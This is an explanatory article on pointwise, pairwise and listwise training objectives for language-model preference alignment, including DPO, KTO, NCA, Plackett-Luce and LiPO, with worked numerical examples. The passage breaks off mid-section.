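# Pointwise and listwise training objectives for preference alignment, and whether pointwise training makes language models more confident

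## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a large language model to write responses people prefer. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. Preference alignment follows, using judgements about which responses are better than others. These judgements may come from human raters, a separate model that predicts what raters would choose, or another language model used as a judge.

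Developers can train models on these judgements using several kinds of objective. A pointwise objective scores each response on its own, a pairwise objective compares two responses to the same prompt, and a listwise objective fits a ranking of several. One hypothesis is that pointwise training leaves a model with coherent but narrow predictions, with high probability on a few responses, while listwise training spreads probability across more responses. Testing this hypothesis requires exact definitions, because researchers use both "pointwise" and "confident" in more than one sense.

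### The policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt x and a response y of K tokens, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, write it in this form:

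π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_K|x, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)

A two-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Responses of ordinary length have extremely small probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, which *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines as a rule that gives each prompt a discrete probability distribution over responses. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so training that raises some of them must lower others, including those of responses that appear nowhere in the training data. A policy can spread its probability over many responses or concentrate it on a few. The hypothesis that pointwise training makes models more confident is about how concentrated this distribution becomes.

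### Reward and the reference policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, break into three phases. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the pretrained model to imitate good responses by raising their probability. Developers then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r(x, y). In the last phase they adjust the policy to earn more reward, while a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference policy, acts as an anchor. The goal is to maximise

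E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over prompts from the data and responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they move apart. Beta sets the price of that movement: a small beta allows large departures from the reference policy, a large one forbids them.

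Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, so a policy that strays far from them can earn high predicted reward for bad text. Second, the penalty keeps the model's responses diverse and prevents a collapse onto single high-reward answers. Concern about models producing too narrow a range of responses therefore predates the comparison of pointwise and listwise losses, and the usual remedy is this penalty, which is separate from both losses.

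This problem has an exact solution, and Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, derive it in a few lines. Divide the objective by beta and change its sign, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of

log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]

The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), repairs that. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution, plus a term in Z(x) that no change to the policy can affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

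π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A toy case in which a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, shows how strongly the result depends on beta.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
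|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.08 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With beta at 1, the policy still writes A more often than B, because A was more likely to begin with. With beta at 0.05, it writes B 97% of the time, although B's reward is only slightly higher than A's. Multiplying every reward by ten would have the same effect as dividing beta by ten. The formula includes the reference policy, the reward and beta, but not the number of responses the training loss handles at once. Anyone who claims that the form of the loss makes a model narrow has to explain why training with one loss would optimize a different reward or stop at a different distance from this optimum.

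### The score, the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

Developers cannot use the optimum directly, since computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right suggests a quantity that one can compute for any policy during training. Call it the score:

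s(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the policy is now more likely to write than the reference policy is, and negative for one it is less likely to write. Every score is zero at the start of training because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. With beta at 0.05, a response whose probability has doubled has a score of about 0.035. To reach a score of 1, its probability would have to grow by a factor of roughly 485 million. An increase that large is possible because any one long response is very improbable to begin with.

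The remaining ingredient is a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of more than two responses.

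That is why the score is enough. The awkward term β · log Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this cancellation, minimises the loss

−log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. The loss falls as the preferred response's score pulls ahead of the other's. DPO needs no separate reward model, and it does not require the policy to write new responses during training.

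Each DPO step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with both changes weighted by β · σ(s(x, y⁻) − s(x, y⁺)). Without the factor β, the weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the preferred response trails by 2, and 0.12 when it leads by 2, so pairs in the wrong order are corrected more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), cites work that found DPO tends to lower the probability of preferred responses in this way.

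In the toy table, B's reward exceeded A's by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means people prefer B to A about 55% of the time, yet with beta at 0.05 the optimal policy writes B about 33 times as often as A. Betas this small are ordinary. Liu and colleagues used 0.05 in their experiments. Mroueh (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, a talk on an alternative to DPO, settled on 0.01 after testing betas up to 0.5, because larger values generally gave worse results on a benchmark graded by another language model. Developers who tune beta for answer quality alone may therefore be choosing a sharply concentrated target without meaning to, whichever loss they use.

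### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise

The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise come from learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that orders web search results. A pointwise ranker predicts the relevance of one document to a query, as a number or a grade. A pairwise ranker predicts which of two documents is more relevant. A listwise ranker fits the order of a whole page of results, often using a measure of how good that order is. Liu and colleagues apply this scheme to language models by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents and the score s as the relevance.

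The analogy with search is useful but incomplete, because a language model's score for a response is tied to the response's probability, and hence to how often the model produces it. A search engine only has to order its documents, so their relevance scores don't need to add up to a fixed total. Two policies can rank the same eight responses identically and still differ greatly in how often they produce the top one.

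Gao and colleagues write the gradient of a preference-training method, which is the direction in which it changes the model, as an average of terms. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a token's log-probability. The coefficient determines whether the token's probability goes up or down, and by how much. They then classify methods by how many responses are needed to compute the coefficient, a criterion that does not depend on the search analogy. A pointwise method needs only the response containing the token, a pairwise method needs two responses to the prompt, and a listwise method needs the whole list.

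A small calculation with three losses from Liu and colleagues illustrates the criterion. Responses A, B and C now have quality labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and all three scores start at zero. The calculation shows whether and how the upward push on A's score changes when C's score rises to 2 and the other scores stay at zero.

- Under a pointwise squared-error loss, (label − score)², the push on A is 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8 before the change and 1.8 after it. C is irrelevant.
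- Under the pairwise logistic loss for A against B, which is the DPO loss, the push is 0.5 before and after. Only a change in A or B would alter it.
- Under a listwise softmax loss, the push is A's share of the labels, 0.6, minus A's share of the exponentiated scores. That comes to 0.27 at first and 0.49 once C has moved, because C has taken probability that the labels assign mostly to A.

The criterion applies to each term of the loss separately. If a developer sums the pairwise loss over every pair in the list, the total push on A depends on C through the pair that contains them both, but each term still needs only two responses. Liu and colleagues also propose a loss, LiPO-λ, that looks like such a sum. They call it listwise because each pair's weight depends on where its two responses rank in the full list.

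The criterion groups methods differently from the usual division between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Gao and colleagues classify proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, as pointwise and DPO as pairwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm, is listwise. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so no response's weight can be computed until all of them have rewards. ReMax, a simpler relative of PPO, subtracts the reward of one extra response, which the model produces by always taking its most probable token. Gao and colleagues discuss ReMax with the pointwise methods for ease of reading but note that by their own rule it should be pairwise.

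### Conflicting uses of the words

Other authors classify these methods differently. Zhu and colleagues agree that PPO is pointwise, but they criticise it because the reward arrives only once per response, so training penalises every part of a sentence equally, including the informative parts. Their own method, LIRE, is listwise in a sense they distinguish from that used in learning-to-rank. It converts the probabilities of the candidate responses into shares that sum to one and weights each response by how far its reward is above or below the average, without fitting a ranking position by position. LIRE still counts as listwise by Gao and colleagues' criterion, because a single response's reward equals the average and the gradient is therefore zero.

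Mroueh calls DPO pointwise because it tries to put the preferred response ahead of the rejected one for each "point" separately, where a point is a prompt together with its preferred and rejected responses. His alternative, which he calls distributional, pools the scores of many preferred responses and many rejected ones, sorts each group, and trains the policy so that the preferred score exceeds the rejected score at every rank. Under this definition, a loss that ranks eight responses to one prompt would presumably be pointwise too.

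*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) bases its classification on the kind of feedback, so a label on a single response counts as pointwise regardless of how training uses it. The survey also classes the reward signals in RLHF as pointwise feedback, although the reward model that produces them is usually trained on pairs. Xiao and Zhu point out that the same pipeline is pairwise when developers train the reward model on comparisons and pointwise when they use it to score each response independently. Developers can also train a reward model pointwise by having raters grade each response, say on a five-point scale, and training the model to predict the grade. Xiao and Zhu caution that this works poorly when raters grade inconsistently.

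Gao and colleagues' criterion is the relevant one for the hypothesis about confidence. Pointwise training supposedly does harm by changing one response's probability without regard to the alternatives. Whether a method does this depends on which quantities it uses to weight the update, and the source of the feedback alone doesn't determine that.

### Loss, data and output

Even when the terms are defined, three separate things are easy to confuse: the form of the loss, the number of responses per prompt in the training data, and the number of answers the model writes in one output.

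Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss function's form. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned model of 770 million parameters, used a larger model to compare the responses with one another, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. They then trained policies on these lists with two pointwise losses, two pairwise losses and three listwise losses. Because all seven losses used the same eight responses per prompt, differences between the resulting policies could not come from some losses having more alternatives in their training data.

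The number of responses per prompt can change while the loss stays the same. A pairwise loss has one comparison to learn from when there are two responses and 28 when there are eight. Liu and colleagues report that training with a pairwise loss on all the pairs in a list can do better than sampling a single pair. A pointwise loss can also use eight responses, and if five of them are good, it will raise the probability of all five. An experiment that compared pointwise training on one response per prompt with listwise training on eight would change both the loss and the number of responses, so a narrower policy in the pointwise arm might simply reflect having fewer responses. Pairwise and listwise losses do need at least two responses per prompt, and with exactly two, the ranking loss of the Plackett-Luce model reduces to the DPO loss.

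The number of answers per output describes what the model writes, not whether its training loss is pointwise or listwise. When asked to name a French river, a model may reply "the Loire", or it may list five rivers in one reply. The policy assigns the five-river list a single probability because it is a single response, and a developer could encourage such lists with a purely pointwise loss by giving them high grades. A listwise loss applied to eight responses that each name one river produces a model that still names one river at a time. A policy that wrote the same five-river list on every attempt would be as concentrated as possible, though a user who read only one reply would probably think it broad.

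## Training on one response at a time

A pointwise loss uses one response and a judgement of it, such as a reward, a grade or a label of good or bad. Because there is no second response to compare against, the loss usually determines the value of each score, whereas DPO determines only the difference between two scores.

The exact solution of the RLHF problem shows what that level should be. Solved for the score, it gives

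s(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

The best policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy does only if the response's reward exceeds a threshold, β · log Z(x). This threshold is higher when the reference policy's other responses are good. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real language model, and pointwise methods differ largely in what they use instead.

### Imitating chosen responses

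Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y|x) for each example response y. Every token of every example has a weight of 1 in the gradient, however probable the response already is. To use this for preference alignment, developers can sample responses from the model and fine-tune on those with a high reward. Gao and colleagues call this rejection sampling fine-tuning and describe it as the simplest pointwise method. Kept responses have weight 1 and discarded ones weight 0, so the developer's reward cut-off replaces the threshold.

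The loss is lowest when the policy writes each kept response as often as it occurs in the training set. If a prompt has ten kept responses and six are identical, the policy should write that response 60% of the time. If only one response survives the filter, its ideal probability is 1, although real training runs stop well short of this. The target is therefore narrower when the developer keeps fewer different responses. One group that Gao and colleagues cite used the method for mathematical reasoning because the kept samples contained a greater variety of reasoning paths.

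The main weakness is that the model learns nothing from the discarded responses. Gao and colleagues also report Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel's argument that a model trained only on good examples learns to copy them without learning what makes other responses worse.

### Weighting by reward

Policy-gradient methods replace the weight of 1 with the reward. Zhu and colleagues write the loss for one response as −R(x, y) · log π(y|x), so the gradient step is R(x, y) times the gradient of log π(y|x). They describe this as encouraging every sample in proportion to its absolute reward. If all rewards are positive, even the worst response has its probability pushed up each time it is sampled.

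That description is right for a single step but misleading about the average. Suppose a policy writes A, B and C equally often, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each time it writes C, training raises C's probability slightly. But it writes A just as often, and those steps are nine times as large. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising A lowers C. On average, the raw score (logit) behind each response's probability changes by that probability times the difference between the response's reward and the policy's mean reward. The average change is +0.13 for A, zero for B and −0.13 for C. Adding 10 to every reward would make individual steps much noisier but leave these averages unchanged. When the policy writes its own training responses, the mean reward therefore acts as a threshold, although it isn't part of the loss.

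The cancellation fails on a fixed dataset because the policy no longer determines how often each response appears. If the data contains equal numbers of A, B and C, the loss is lowest when their probabilities are proportional to their rewards, which gives 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. Adding 1 to every reward changes these probabilities to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.24. Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of a response with a negative reward approaches zero.

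PPO limits such runaway changes by clipping. It weights each token by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token is than the policy's usual choice at that point. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction of its advantage, relative to the policy before the update, clipping sets the token's gradient to zero. A second network, the critic, estimates the baseline for the advantage from the prompt and the text so far, so PPO needs no other response for comparison and remains pointwise.

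In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a version of PPO for fixed data that shows how clipping affects the level. They gave preferred responses a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, and measured every change against the original reference policy. They set the clipping limits at 0.25 and 4, so a token with a positive advantage receives no further push once it is four times as likely as under the reference policy, and a token with a negative advantage receives none once it is a quarter as likely.

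### Fitting the score to a label

The two pointwise losses that Liu and colleagues tested use a label ψ between 0 and 1 for each response. The first, squared error, pushes the score by 2(ψ − s), which is zero when the score equals the label. The second is the sigmoid cross-entropy,

−ψ · log σ(s) − (1 − ψ) · log(1 − σ(s))

This loss treats the label ψ as the probability that the response is good and σ(s) as the model's estimate of that probability. The push on the score is ψ − σ(s), which is zero when s = log(ψ/(1 − ψ)). In both cases, the push on the log-probability is beta times the push on the score.

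The score is defined so that a response with score s is exp(s/β) times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. With β = 0.05, this ratio is exp(20s).

| Label | Squared error: target score | Change in probability | Sigmoid: target score | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | up by e², about 7.4 times | −2.20 | down by e⁴⁴, about 10¹⁹ times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | up by e¹⁰, about 22,000 times | 0 | none |
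| 0.9 | 0.9 | up by e¹⁸, about 66 million times | 2.20 | up by e⁴⁴, about 10¹⁹ times |

Both losses rank the responses in the same order, but they move the worst one in opposite directions. Squared error raises every response with a positive label, so its threshold is effectively zero. The sigmoid loss has a threshold of 0.5 and lowers every response with a label below that. Neither threshold comes from the reward problem. A developer could make squared error lower the poor responses by subtracting 0.5 from every label, without changing the order.

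Spread evenly over 100 tokens, a factor of e¹⁸ makes each token only about 20% more likely, and a factor of e⁴⁴ makes each about 55% more likely. For short answers, such factors can be impossible. If the reference policy already answers "Yes" 30% of the time, the probability of "Yes" can grow by a factor of 3.3 at most, so training can't raise its score above 0.06, let alone to 0.9.

The squared-error targets cannot all hold at once, because a policy cannot make every possible response more likely. Liu and colleagues' labels are win rates, which average about 0.5 for each prompt. Even the below-average responses among the eight are supposed to become more likely. The extra probability has to come from responses outside the training data, and there are many of those when texts are long.

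The result is quite different when there are no other responses to take probability from. Suppose that A, B and C, with labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, are the only possible responses and that the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The squared-error loss is then lowest at probabilities of about 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10. If the labels are the true rewards, the exact RLHF solution with the same beta gives A 99.9%. The pointwise loss leaves the policy far less concentrated here than the RLHF solution it is meant to reach, because no response can get near its target and the minimum is a compromise among the three.

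### Desirable and undesirable: KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. They base it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point is z₀, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Writing u for s(x, y) − β · z₀, the distance of the score from that point, the losses are

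- λ_D · (1 − σ(u)) for a desirable response
- λ_U · σ(u) for an undesirable one

The constants λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, respectively. Training pushes the score up for a desirable response and down for an undesirable one, and the size of the push is λ · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)). With λ at 1, the push is 0.25 when the score is at the reference point, 0.10 when it is 2 above or below, and under 0.01 when it is 5 above or below.

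KTO therefore gives little weight both to responses the policy already handles well and to those it handles very badly. DPO also gives little weight to the first group, but it corrects the second most strongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's behavior an advantage because a response labeled "desirable" that scores very low may be mislabeled. They also acknowledge that the model may never learn from examples that are difficult but correct.

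Unlike the two regression losses, KTO has no finite target for the score. If 60% of raters call a response desirable and 40% call it undesirable, the sigmoid loss balances the two groups at a score of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under KTO with equal λ, each label pushes equally hard at any given score, so the net push stays upward, although it weakens as the score rises. KTO therefore pushes the score up without limit for both this response and one with unanimous approval, but at the same score the push on this response is a fifth as strong.

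The reference point is meant to stop training from raising probabilities indiscriminately. If the policy drifts far from the reference policy as it raises the probability of a desirable response, z₀ rises as well and u hardly improves. Computing z₀ properly would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-probability ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They use the result for every example in the batch. A KTO weight therefore depends slightly on responses to other prompts, but not on a second response to the same prompt, so KTO is pointwise under the definition used here.

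A loss that pushes a response's probability upward doesn't guarantee that it rises, because all responses share the same network and an update for one affects others. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that when the learning rate (the size of each training step) is too high, the scores of desirable and undesirable responses both decline. In one limit, their method also comes close to plain imitation. When they trained only on desirable responses with beta at 0.01, the model averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

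### Estimating the threshold: NCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive a loss that does have the right threshold, at least in theory. Their method, NCA, turns alignment into a classification problem about single responses. Imagine a response that comes with equal chance from the optimal policy or from the reference policy. The task is to tell which. Let w be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the response. By the exact solution, w = exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x), where α plays the part of beta in the reward problem. The chance that the response came from the optimal policy is w/(1 + w), and NCA uses σ(s) as the trained policy's estimate of that chance. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the loss is

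−w · log σ(s) − log σ(−s)

The first term pushes the score up by w · (1 − σ(s)) and the second pushes it down by σ(s). They balance when exp(s) = w, which means s = r(x, y)/α − log Z(x). If the beta in the score is 1, the policy that meets this condition is exactly the optimal one.

In practice Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) from the K rated responses to a prompt. They divide each reward by α, exponentiate it, and compute each response's share of the total. The weight w is K times that share. For rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with α at 1, w is 1.42, 0.95 and 0.64. With beta also at 1, these are the factors by which the probabilities should change. Their average is 1, so the best response gains probability from the other two and, unlike squared error, the loss doesn't need probability from outside the list. A smaller beta spreads the factors further apart. At 0.05 they become about 1,040,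 0.35 and 0.0001, and their average is no longer 1.

NCA also works with a single pair of responses, where w is 2 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one. The preferred score rises to log 2, about 0.69, while the rejected score can fall indefinitely. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, the likelihood of preferred responses rose under NCA but fell under DPO, which constrains only the gap between the two scores.

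### The practical case for pointwise training

Pointwise methods can use judgements that arrive one at a time, such as a user's approval of a single answer. To test whether KTO relies on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from a preference dataset. This cut the training data by 72%, and the method still worked. They found that KTO also works with imbalanced data, and they recommend setting λ_D at 10 to 15 times λ_U when there are ten undesirable responses for every desirable one. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage.

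Another argument for training on one response at a time is that it needs fewer judgements. Chen and colleagues point out that rating K responses takes K judgements, while comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2. For 64 responses, that is 64 judgements against 2,016. The saving is mostly in collecting judgements, because most of the compute in training goes to running the network on each response to get its score, and a pairwise loss can reuse those scores for every pair. The saving disappears if the labels come from comparisons, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

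Pointwise losses can also use how good a response is, not just its rank. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists of responses, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order treats them identically. Training with squared error and beta at 0.05 aims to increase the probability of the best response relative to the worst by a factor of about 300 million in the first list and 1.5 in the second. The listwise softmax loss also uses label values, so this is an advantage over rank-only losses but not over listwise training in general.

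Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, chose squared error for both of these reasons. They trained a small network to pick the best of many sampled responses for a particular user and left the language model unchanged. Pairwise and listwise losses performed about as well in their tests, so they present the pointwise loss as a sensible default rather than the source of their results.

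Training on absolute grades requires raters to use the same scale. If one rater marks everything 0.2 higher than another, squared error with beta at 0.05 makes the target probabilities for that rater's responses e⁴, or about 55, times as high. This offset doesn't affect a comparison between two responses marked by the same rater.

### When the weight depends on other responses

Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes policy gradient updates less noisy, but the method is no longer pointwise. If responses A, B and C earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their weights after the subtraction are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. If C had earned 0.7 instead, the average would be 0.7 and B's weight would be −0.2. Training would then make B less likely, although neither its text nor its reward had changed. A baseline averaged over earlier prompts would not have this effect, since it involves no other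 response to the same prompt.

Subtracting the group average, however, barely affects the outcome of training. When the policy writes its own responses, the average update keeps the same direction and only becomes smaller, by one eighth for a group of eight. Because probabilities sum to one, the average pointwise update already depends on how each response's reward differs from the policy's mean reward. If pointwise policy gradients make a model narrow, switching to a group average alone is unlikely to fix it.

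In several methods in this family, the training data for one response also depends on the other responses to the same prompt. Keeping the best of n samples requires comparing them, though keeping every sample above a fixed reward does not. NCA computes its shares from the rewards of all K responses. Liu and colleagues' labels are win rates within a list, and Ma and colleagues rescale their targets to have the same mean and spread for every prompt. A strict reading of the definition would exclude every method with this dependence from the pointwise family. But in each case, the other responses matter only through their rewards or labels, which are fixed before the update. Under a listwise softmax loss, a response's weight also changes with the probabilities that the policy currently gives to the other responses.

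## Training on a ranked list of responses

The training data for a listwise loss contain a ranking of the responses from best to worst, a reward for each response, or both. Listwise losses differ in which of these they use and in how they compare the scores.

### The Plackett-Luce loss

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the responses still available. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the stages:

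P(y₁ first, y₂ second, …, y_K last) = ∏ₖ exp(r(x, y_k)) / [exp(r(x, y_k)) + … + exp(r(x, y_K))]

Rafailov and colleagues turn this into a loss with the same substitution they use for DPO. The Z(x) term cancels at every stage, as it does for a pair, so the scores replace the rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability. Liu and colleagues identify this loss as ListMLE, which Xia and colleagues proposed for search engines in 2008.

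Suppose that a rater ranks A above B above C, and that the policy's scores are 2, 1 and 0.

- Stage 1, A from all three: e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665
- Stage 2, B from B and C: e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731
- Stage 3, C on its own: 1

The ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, so the loss is −log 0.486, or about 0.72. With two responses, only the first stage involves a choice. Its probability is exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)] = σ(s₁ − s₂), and the loss is the DPO loss.

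The push on a response's score is 1 minus the sum of its shares at all the stages where it was still available. In the example, the pushes are +0.33 for A, +0.02 for B and −0.36 for C. When training starts and all scores are zero, they are +0.67, +0.17 and −0.83. For a ranking of eight, the starting pushes run from +0.88 for the best response through +0.12 for the fifth to −1.72 for the last, so the loss begins by raising the top five. The DPO loss summed over all 28 pairs also begins by raising several responses, in this case the top four. Most of this effect therefore comes from training on the whole list, with either loss, so it seems to be only weak evidence that the listwise loss itself keeps alternative responses likely.

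*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced preference ranking optimization (PRO), which uses the same product of stages but scores each response by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. PRO also adds a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the top response. In the paper's experiments, this term has a weight of 0.05 × (l − 1)², where l is the length of the ranking, so the weight is 0.05 for two responses and 0.8 for five. Liu and colleagues treat PRO and listwise DPO as one method, which is accurate only for the ranking part. Training with PRO on long rankings also puts heavy weight on pointwise imitation of the top response, so PRO is a poor test of what a listwise loss does by itself.

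### The shift test

Adding 5 to all three scores in the example gives 7, 6 and 5. Every exponential in the Plackett-Luce formula grows by the same factor, e⁵, which cancels at each stage, so the ranking's probability is still 0.486 and the loss is still 0.72. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged.

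The pointwise squared-error loss behaves differently. With labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is

(0.9 − 2)² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 1.47

before the shift and

(0.9 − 7)² + (0.5 − 6)² + (0.1 − 5)² = 91.47

after it. Squared error constrains the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. The Plackett-Luce loss constrains the differences and leaves the level free.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that a policy can't shift the scores of all possible responses by the same amount, because the probabilities must sum to one. But the loss covers only the K responses in the list, and their scores can shift together. With beta at 0.05, subtracting 1 from each of the three scores makes A, B and C each about 485 million times less likely. The loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to unranked responses. A policy can therefore order the list perfectly and still almost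 never generate any response on it. DPO also allows this shift, and listwise training doesn't prevent it. PRO's supervised term does restrict it, because that term rewards a higher probability for the top response.

### Matching a target distribution

A softmax cross-entropy loss replaces the ranking with a target share for each response. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, which comes from a search-ranking method called ListNet, the target is the response's label divided by the sum of the labels. Labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give targets of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The policy's own share for a response is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) over the list, and the loss is

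−Σᵢ targetᵢ · log shareᵢ

The push on each score is the target minus the share. At scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pushes are −0.07 for A, +0.09 for B and −0.02 for C. The loss lowers A's score, even though A is the best response, because A's share already exceeds its target. The Plackett-Luce loss would still raise A's score at these values. The softmax loss also passes the shift test, since the shares depend only on differences between scores.

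The target shares of 60%, 33% and 7% for A, B and C come from scores, not from probabilities, so they are not the proportions in which the policy should write the three responses. With beta at 0.05, matching the target ratio of 1.8 between A and B requires increasing A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. A policy that fits the target can therefore be extremely narrow even when the target distribution looks broad.

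### Weighting pairs by position

LambdaLoss, on which Liu and colleagues base LiPO-λ, starts from the pairwise logistic loss and multiplies each pair by a weight. The weight is the amount by which a ranking metric would change if the two responses swapped places. The metric is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up a gain for each response, 2^label − 1, divided by the logarithm of 1 plus its position. Good responses near the top of the list contribute most. For responses i and j, the weight is

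|gainᵢ − gainⱼ| × |1/log(1 + positionᵢ) − 1/log(1 + positionⱼ)|

where the positions come from the policy's current scores.

With the usual labels, scores of 2, 1 and 0, and logarithms to base 2, the weight is 0.17 for A against B, 0.40 for A against C, and 0.04 for B against C. Training concentrates on keeping the worst response out of first place and puts little weight on the order at the bottom. If C's score rises to 3, A and B drop to second and third place, and the weight on their comparison falls from 0.17 to 0.06, although neither response has changed. This dependence on a third response makes the loss listwise. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the order nor the gaps, so it leaves this loss unchanged too.

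Liu and colleagues cite evidence from search that ranking metrics are easier to optimize when the positions come from the model's current scores rather than from the labels. They also tried replacing either factor in the weight with a constant, but the full DCG weight worked best on both of their datasets.

### Expected reward over the list

Zhu and colleagues avoid both rankings and target shares. LIRE first converts the policy's probabilities for the M listed responses into shares:

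P(yⱼ) = exp(log π(yⱼ|x)/T) / Σᵢ exp(log π(yᵢ|x)/T)

The temperature T matters because long responses can differ enormously in probability. If two responses have log-probabilities of −80 and −100, the first gets almost the whole share at T = 1 but only 73% at T = 20. LIRE then minimises −Σⱼ P(yⱼ) · R(x, yⱼ), which maximises the average reward of a response drawn according to these shares. The formula has no reference policy.

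The push on the log-probability of each response is

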